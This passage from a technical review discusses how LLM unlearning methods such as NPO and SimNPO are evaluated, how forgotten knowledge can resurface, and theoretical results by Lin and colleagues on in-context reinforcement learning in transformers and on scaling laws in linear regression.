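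Ataee and Triantafillou also estimated how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights. For both methods, the change was about twice as large on neighbouring text as on the target text. But on the Harry Potter books, NPO's changes were almost entirely confined to the target, so NPO does not always affect neighbouring text this much.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ranked NPO sixth of ten on models that handle both images and text. NPO scored 0.630 overall, barely above the 0.622 of the model before unlearning. The retrained model scored only 0.638, lower than three of the unlearning methods, so this score does not separate good unlearning from bad very well. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Sijia Liu co-authored both this paper and the SimNPO paper.

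In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model forgets a fact or only particular questions about it. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same published claims, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. With OLMo-3-7B and claims from computer science, NPO with a retain loss lowered accuracy on the unlearned questions from 94.2% to 81.5%, while accuracy on the other set barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.6%.

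Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface wording, but their results with Llama-3-8B do not quite fit. Accuracy on medical claims fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the unlearned questions and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the others, so the forgetting carried over to the others. But MMLU accuracy also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, which suggests much of the change was general damage. Without a retain loss, both NPO and SimNPO noticeably reduced general scores.

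### Penalising every word

NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of a whole answer, including words such as "the" and "is" that reveal none of the information to be forgotten. The retrained model would still use those words in the same places, so the definition of unlearning gives no reason to suppress them.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, attribute much of NPO's damage to this. In their test on the 5% TOFU task, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten epochs. Fan and colleagues saw a far smaller drop with a retain loss, so the size of the problem depends on the set-up.

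Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4 pick out the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, because the model also forgot the ordinary words, which the loss no longer targeted. Training the model to keep the ordinary words slowed the decline considerably. Their proposed method includes this training and replaces NPO's loss with one that directly lowers the model's raw scores for the unwanted words. NPO's loss instead lowers the probabilities of those words, which also depend on the scores of every other word.

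SimNPO does not resolve the objection, because dividing by length gives every token in an answer the same weight. A retain loss helps indirectly by training the model on ordinary sentences. The version of DOOR that gives extra weight to important tokens is closer to what Zhou and colleagues want, although Zhao and colleagues designed it for refusals.

### Scores that overstate forgetting, and knowledge that returns

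Several of these benchmarks use measures that can count a change of wording as a loss of knowledge. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, give the example of a question about who wrote the Harry Potter series. A wrong name in the expected sentence can overlap more with the reference answer than the right name in a different sentence, so a model that answers correctly can appear to have forgotten more than one that answers incorrectly. MUSE's question scores use this kind of overlap. Multiple-choice tests like WMDP can instead miss a loss of knowledge, since a model may reach the right answer by reasoning rather than recall.

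The adversarial prompts in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* also worked on models after unlearning with NPO and SimNPO. At least 72.8% of attempts produced leaks, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

Knowledge can also come back when someone changes the model after unlearning. Any model can learn facts from fresh training, so Dorna and colleagues compared how quickly unlearned and retrained models learned the forget set. They tested a pool of models that included NPO and SimNPO models. Many of the models that had passed a forgetting test recovered the material faster than a retrained model learned it, which suggests that traces had remained. Storing the weights at lower precision also made some unlearned models score as if they remembered more, without any new training.

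SimNPO seems to hold up better than NPO here. After further training on a fifth of the forget set, its forget quality stayed higher and declined more slowly. Unlike NPO, it was not especially vulnerable on short answers. *LACUNA (2026)*, which tests whether unlearned personal details resurface, provides some outside support, as SimNPO was one of the two most resistant methods.

On WMDP, however, Ataee and Triantafillou found that further training restored 6 to 30 percentage points of accuracy to models unlearned with five methods, including NPO and SimNPO. Models unlearned with the other methods they tested this way recovered almost nothing, but those methods had either barely changed the model or ruined its general abilities.

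## What has Lin proved about transformers and scaling laws?

Like the theorem on NPO's drift, Lin's theorems about transformers and scaling laws hold in settings much simpler than a real language model.

### Learning to act from a history

A model doing in-context reinforcement learning improves its choices using the actions and rewards in its input, while its weights stay fixed. The simplest case is a bandit problem. For example, a player faces five slot machines with unknown payout rates and picks one in each of 200 rounds. Trying every machine costs money, but settling too early may mean missing the best one. The player's regret is the reward lost compared with always playing the best machine.

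In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) analysed a way to train a transformer to play such games. The trainer draws many sets of machines at random. On each set, one algorithm plays all the rounds to generate a history, and an expert labels every round with an action. The transformer learns to predict each label from the history up to that round. It then plays on new machines by sampling actions from its predictions, and each result goes into its input for the next round.

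What the transformer learns depends on the expert. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the algorithm that generated the history, so the transformer learns to copy that algorithm.

In another version, the decision-pretrained transformer, the expert knows the payout rates and always names the best machine. The transformer cannot copy this expert because it never sees the rates. If machine 3 was the best in 70% of the training cases with a certain history, the prediction loss is lowest when the transformer gives machine 3 a probability of 0.7 after that history. Playing each machine with the probability that it is the best is called Thompson sampling, so training on the expert's answers produces a sensible strategy for playing without knowing the rates.

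### What Theorem 6 guarantees

Theorem 6 makes this precise. It compares the trained model with the expert's average behaviour given the history, which in the example is Thompson sampling. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their expected total rewards over $T$ rounds differ by at most a constant times

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

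Here $n$ is the number of training histories, and $\log\mathcal{N}$ measures the model's capacity, meaning how many distinguishable strategies its weights could produce. $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain even with the best possible weights. The mismatch factor $\mathcal{R}$ measures how much the expert's average behaviour differs from that of the algorithm that generated the histories, and equals 1 when the two are the same.

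The theorem applies to any class of models, not just transformers. It assumes that training finds the weights that best fit the labels, which gradient descent on a transformer is not guaranteed to do.

### Transformers that carry out known algorithms

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, so Lin and colleagues also proved that transformers can carry out three good algorithms. These existence results specify suitable weights but don't show that training would find them.

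The first algorithm, LinUCB, is for bandit problems in which each action is a list of $d$ numbers and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. LinUCB estimates the weights by regression, adds a bonus to actions whose reward is uncertain, and picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus bonus. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible set of weights at random and picks the action that would be best if they were correct. UCB-VI handles problems where actions also change the player's situation. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried there.

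In the LinUCB construction, successive layers run steps of accelerated gradient descent on the regression problem. The number of steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, rather than $T$ as with plain gradient descent, so the transformer can be much shallower. Thompson sampling also requires a matrix square root, which the layers approximate. For UCB-VI, a transformer with $2H+8$ layers reproduces a slightly randomised version of the algorithm exactly, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

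### How loose the guarantee is

Combining these results gives a bound on the trained transformer's regret. For LinUCB with $A$ actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$d\sqrt{T} + T^2\sqrt{\frac{T^{3.5}d^2A^3}{n}}.$$

The first term is LinUCB's regret, and the second is the regret added by learning it from examples. Making the second no larger than the first takes about $T^{6.5}A^3$ histories, or about $10^{18}$ with 200 rounds and 10 actions.

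Lin and colleagues used 100,000 histories in their experiment with those values and $d=5$, and the transformer's regret was only slightly higher than LinUCB's. With that many histories, the learning term is about 200 million, though no player could have lost more than 2,000 in that game. The theorem therefore does not explain why training worked so well. The existence proof may not describe what the trained model does either, since it allows up to 40 attention heads per layer for 10 actions and the trained model had 4.

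The transformer also beat Thompson sampling in this experiment, but that comparison is weak evidence because the Thompson sampler assumed a different distribution of weights from the one that generated the problems. A second experiment, with five slot machines and the best machine as the label, was a fairer test. The transformer closely matched Thompson sampling, which is the best a model trained to imitate it can do. Both did worse than UCB, the version of LinUCB for separate machines.

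### Mismatched histories and unfamiliar games

The mismatch factor can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose the histories come from random play on five machines, while the strategy to be learned picks one machine with certainty in each round. Each round then multiplies $\mathcal{R}$ by 5, so $\mathcal{R}$ is about $10^{140}$ after 200 rounds. Lin and colleagues recommend including some histories from the expert or a similar algorithm. If half the histories come from the strategy to be learned, $\mathcal{R}$ is at most 2.

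In their tests, a larger mismatch increased regret, but much less than this worst case allows. A transformer trained only on random play still imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds.

The guarantee also covers only games drawn from the training distribution. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their trained transformers generalised poorly when the rewards shifted or the game lasted longer than in training. Transformers that carried out LinUCB would cope better with both changes, so these models had probably learned something narrower.

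Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested the link to Thompson sampling more directly. If the machines don't change over time, the order of past results should not affect how a Thompson sampler chooses. It should treat a win on machine 1 followed by a loss on machine 2 the same as the loss followed by the win. Decision-pretrained transformers consistently failed tests of this kind, even when their rewards closely tracked Thompson sampling's. Designing the model to ignore order did not remove all the failures, because the tests also compared histories that differed in other irrelevant ways.

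This is consistent with Theorem 6, which allows for error when the data are finite. But it means a transformer can get about as much reward as Thompson sampling while choosing actions differently.

### Later theory of in-context reinforcement learning

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) addressed the assumption that training succeeds. They trained a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in real transformers, to reproduce the updates of the SARSA algorithm. SARSA moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action.

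They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to weights that carry out this update exactly, if the training problems are varied enough and the weights start close to a solution. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee in the field. It is an advance on an existence proof, but it applies to a much smaller model than the ones Lin and colleagues trained.

Other work relaxes different assumptions. Lin and colleagues used ReLU attention for technical reasons, while *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies standard softmax attention. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a very similar framework for environments that change over time. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shi and colleagues extended the imitation guarantee to two-player games, and Park and colleagues removed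 the need for an expert's labels by training models to minimise regret directly.

### The puzzle of the missing variance

Lin's work on scaling laws starts from a disagreement between theory and measurement. When researchers train language models of many sizes on different amounts of data, the test error is close to

$$R^* + \frac{c_1}{M^{a_1}} + \frac{c_2}{N^{a_2}},$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the amount of data and $R^*$ is error that no model could remove. In this formula a larger model is always better.

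Classical statistics divides the avoidable error into approximation error (what the best model of a given size still gets wrong), bias (how far training falls short of that best model on average) and variance (how much the result depends on which examples were in the training set). Variance normally grows with the number of parameters, because a larger model can fit noise more easily. It should eventually make larger models worse, but the measured scaling laws have no variance term.

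Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, looked for the missing variance in a problem they could solve. The number to be predicted is a weighted sum of infinitely many features, plus noise. The data have variance $i^{-a}$ in the $i$-th direction, for some $a>1$, so they vary less in each successive direction. The model's inputs are only $M$ random combinations of the features, and it learns one weight for each. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights after each example, using each of the $N$ examples once.

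With a suitable step size, and ignoring logarithms, the avoidable error is of order

$$M^{-(a-1)} + N^{-(a-1)/a}.$$

A rough count of directions explains the two terms. A model with $M$ parameters can capture about $M$ directions, and the signal in the remaining directions adds up to about $M^{-(a-1)}$. Training takes longer to learn directions in which the data vary less. After $N$ examples, it has learned roughly the directions $i$ with $N i^{-a} > 1$, or the first $N^{1/a}$. The signal beyond them adds up to about $N^{-(a-1)/a}$.

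If $a=2$, the error is about $1/M + 1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose the compute budget is $C=MN$, since each example updates all $M$ weights. The best split roughly balances the two terms, so $M=\sqrt{N}$. Then $M$ is of order $C^{1/3}$ and $N$ is of order $C^{2/3}$. With eight times as much compute, the model should therefore be twice as large and trained on four times as much data, which halves the avoidable error.

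Lin and colleagues simulated this regression problem and fitted the usual scaling formula to the results. For $a=2$, the fitted exponents were 1.07 for model size and 0.49 for data, compared with the predicted 1 and 0.5. For $a=1.5$, they were 0.54 and 0.34, compared with 0.5 and 0.33. This agreement is good, and slightly better than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem determines the error only up to a constant factor.

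### Where the variance goes

The theorem also gives the size of the variance. With a constant initial step size, it is about $\min\{M, N^{1/a}\}/N$, the number of directions learned divided by the number of examples. For $a=2$ and 10,000 examples, again without constants and logarithms, the terms are:

| Parameters $M$ | Model-size term | Data term | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
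| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Variance grows with model size at first but stops growing at 100 parameters. Beyond that point, a larger model has more directions, but one pass over the data is too short to learn the extra ones, so the model doesn't fit their noise either. Lin and colleagues call this implicit regularisation, because SGD limits the model without an explicit penalty.

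They also describe the variance as strictly higher order than the other errors, and so nearly unobservable. That is true when $M^a$ is far below $N$, as in the first row, or when the step size shrinks as the data grow. But for a large model with a constant initial step size, the variance is of order $N^{1/a}/N = N^{-(a-1)/a}$, the same order as the data term, so it changes the constant in front of that term but not the exponent. The scaling law is still correct, but the answer to the puzzle is that variance stops growing with model size, not that it becomes negligible.

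This tie is specific to the paper's basic case. In a more general version, the $i$-th direction contributes $i^{-b}$ to the signal, and the basic case has $b=a$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, more of the signal lies in directions that are slow to learn, and the variance really is of smaller order. If $b$ is between $a$ and $a+1$, variance dominates in a large model at a constant initial step size, and recovering a clean scaling law requires smaller steps.

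### How far this resembles a language model

Lin and colleagues use linear regression to model scaling laws, but it differs from a language model in three ways. Its features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. Its data are Gaussian, and it minimises squared error instead of predicting the next word. Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow clean scaling laws for the same reason, since they usually train for one pass or a few over their data, but the theorem does not prove this.

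The theory's exponents allow a rough comparison with those fitted to language models. In the basic case, a model-size exponent of 0.34 implies $a=1.34$ and hence a data exponent of about 0.25. This is fairly close to the well-known Chinchilla fit, cited by Lin and colleagues, which has exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. A later re-analysis of Chinchilla gives 0.35 and 0.37, which the regression theory cannot produce because its data exponent is always smaller than its model-size exponent.

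Dai and Zheng (2026) nonetheless built on the regression model in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extending it to training data from several domains, such as code and mathematics. They assume that domains share basic skills but compete for the model's capacity to learn specialised ones. With parameters fitted on small models, their version predicted effective data mixtures for larger ones.

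### When repeated data helps

The one-pass theory assumes that SGD always has new examples to train on. In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) studied the same regression problem when SGD makes repeated passes over a fixed set of $N$ examples.

More steps let the model learn directions it would otherwise not reach. With $L$ steps it learns about $L^{1/a}$ of them, so the signal it misses shrinks to $L^{-(b-1)/a}$. The variance grows meanwhile to $L^{1/a}/N$, because repetition adds steps without adding information. The two balance at about $L=N^{a/b}$, or $N^{a/b-1}$ passes. For a sufficiently large model, the avoidable error then compares as follows:

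$$\text{one pass: } N^{-(b-1)/a}, \qquad \text{several passes: } N^{-(b-1)/b}.$$

Several passes give a better rate only if $a>b$ and the data are scarce for the size of the model, with $N$ far below $M^b$. If $a=b$, as in the basic case of the 2024 paper, the variance already matches the data term after one pass, so repetition cannot improve the exponent. If $N$ is far above $M^b$, the model's size limits performance, and more passes don't help.

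The simulations used $a=2$ and $b=1.5$, for which the theory predicts that the error falls as $N^{-0.25}$ with one pass and $N^{-0.33}$ with several. The fitted exponents were close to these predictions. At these rates, halving the avoidable error takes 16 times as much data with one pass but only 8 times with several. The best number of passes grows as $N^{1/3}$, from roughly 10 for 1,000 examples to 100 for a million.

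Repeating examples reduces the amount of data needed for a given error, but not the compute. For the same $a$ and $b$ and a compute budget of $10^{12}$, the best one-pass run uses about $10^8$ examples, while a multi-pass run can reach the same order of error with about $10^6$.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made this analysis more precise in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They point out that Lin's bounds ignore constant factors, so the bounds show only that the value of a few passes is proportional to that of the same amount of new data, not that the two are equal. They measured the value of repetition by how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to do as well as $K$ passes over the original. For two kinds of linear regression problem, they proved that this number is almost exactly $K$ when $K$ is small, then levels off as $K$ grows, at a value that rises with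 the size of the original dataset.

They also tested the idea on a language model with 0.3 billion parameters, training it for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They counted repetition as losing its value once $K$ passes had only the same effect as $0.75K$ datasets of new text. On their fitted curve, that point comes at about five passes for a billion tokens, and the number of passes rises slowly with the logarithm of the dataset's size. An earlier empirical law by Muennighoff and colleagues had assumed that the benefit of repetition depends only on the number of passes.

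The evidence for the logarithm is limited to one small model and five dataset sizes. The main runs also used a constant learning rate, but in the theory for one of the two regression problems, a decaying learning rate puts a fixed limit on the value of repetition, however large the dataset.
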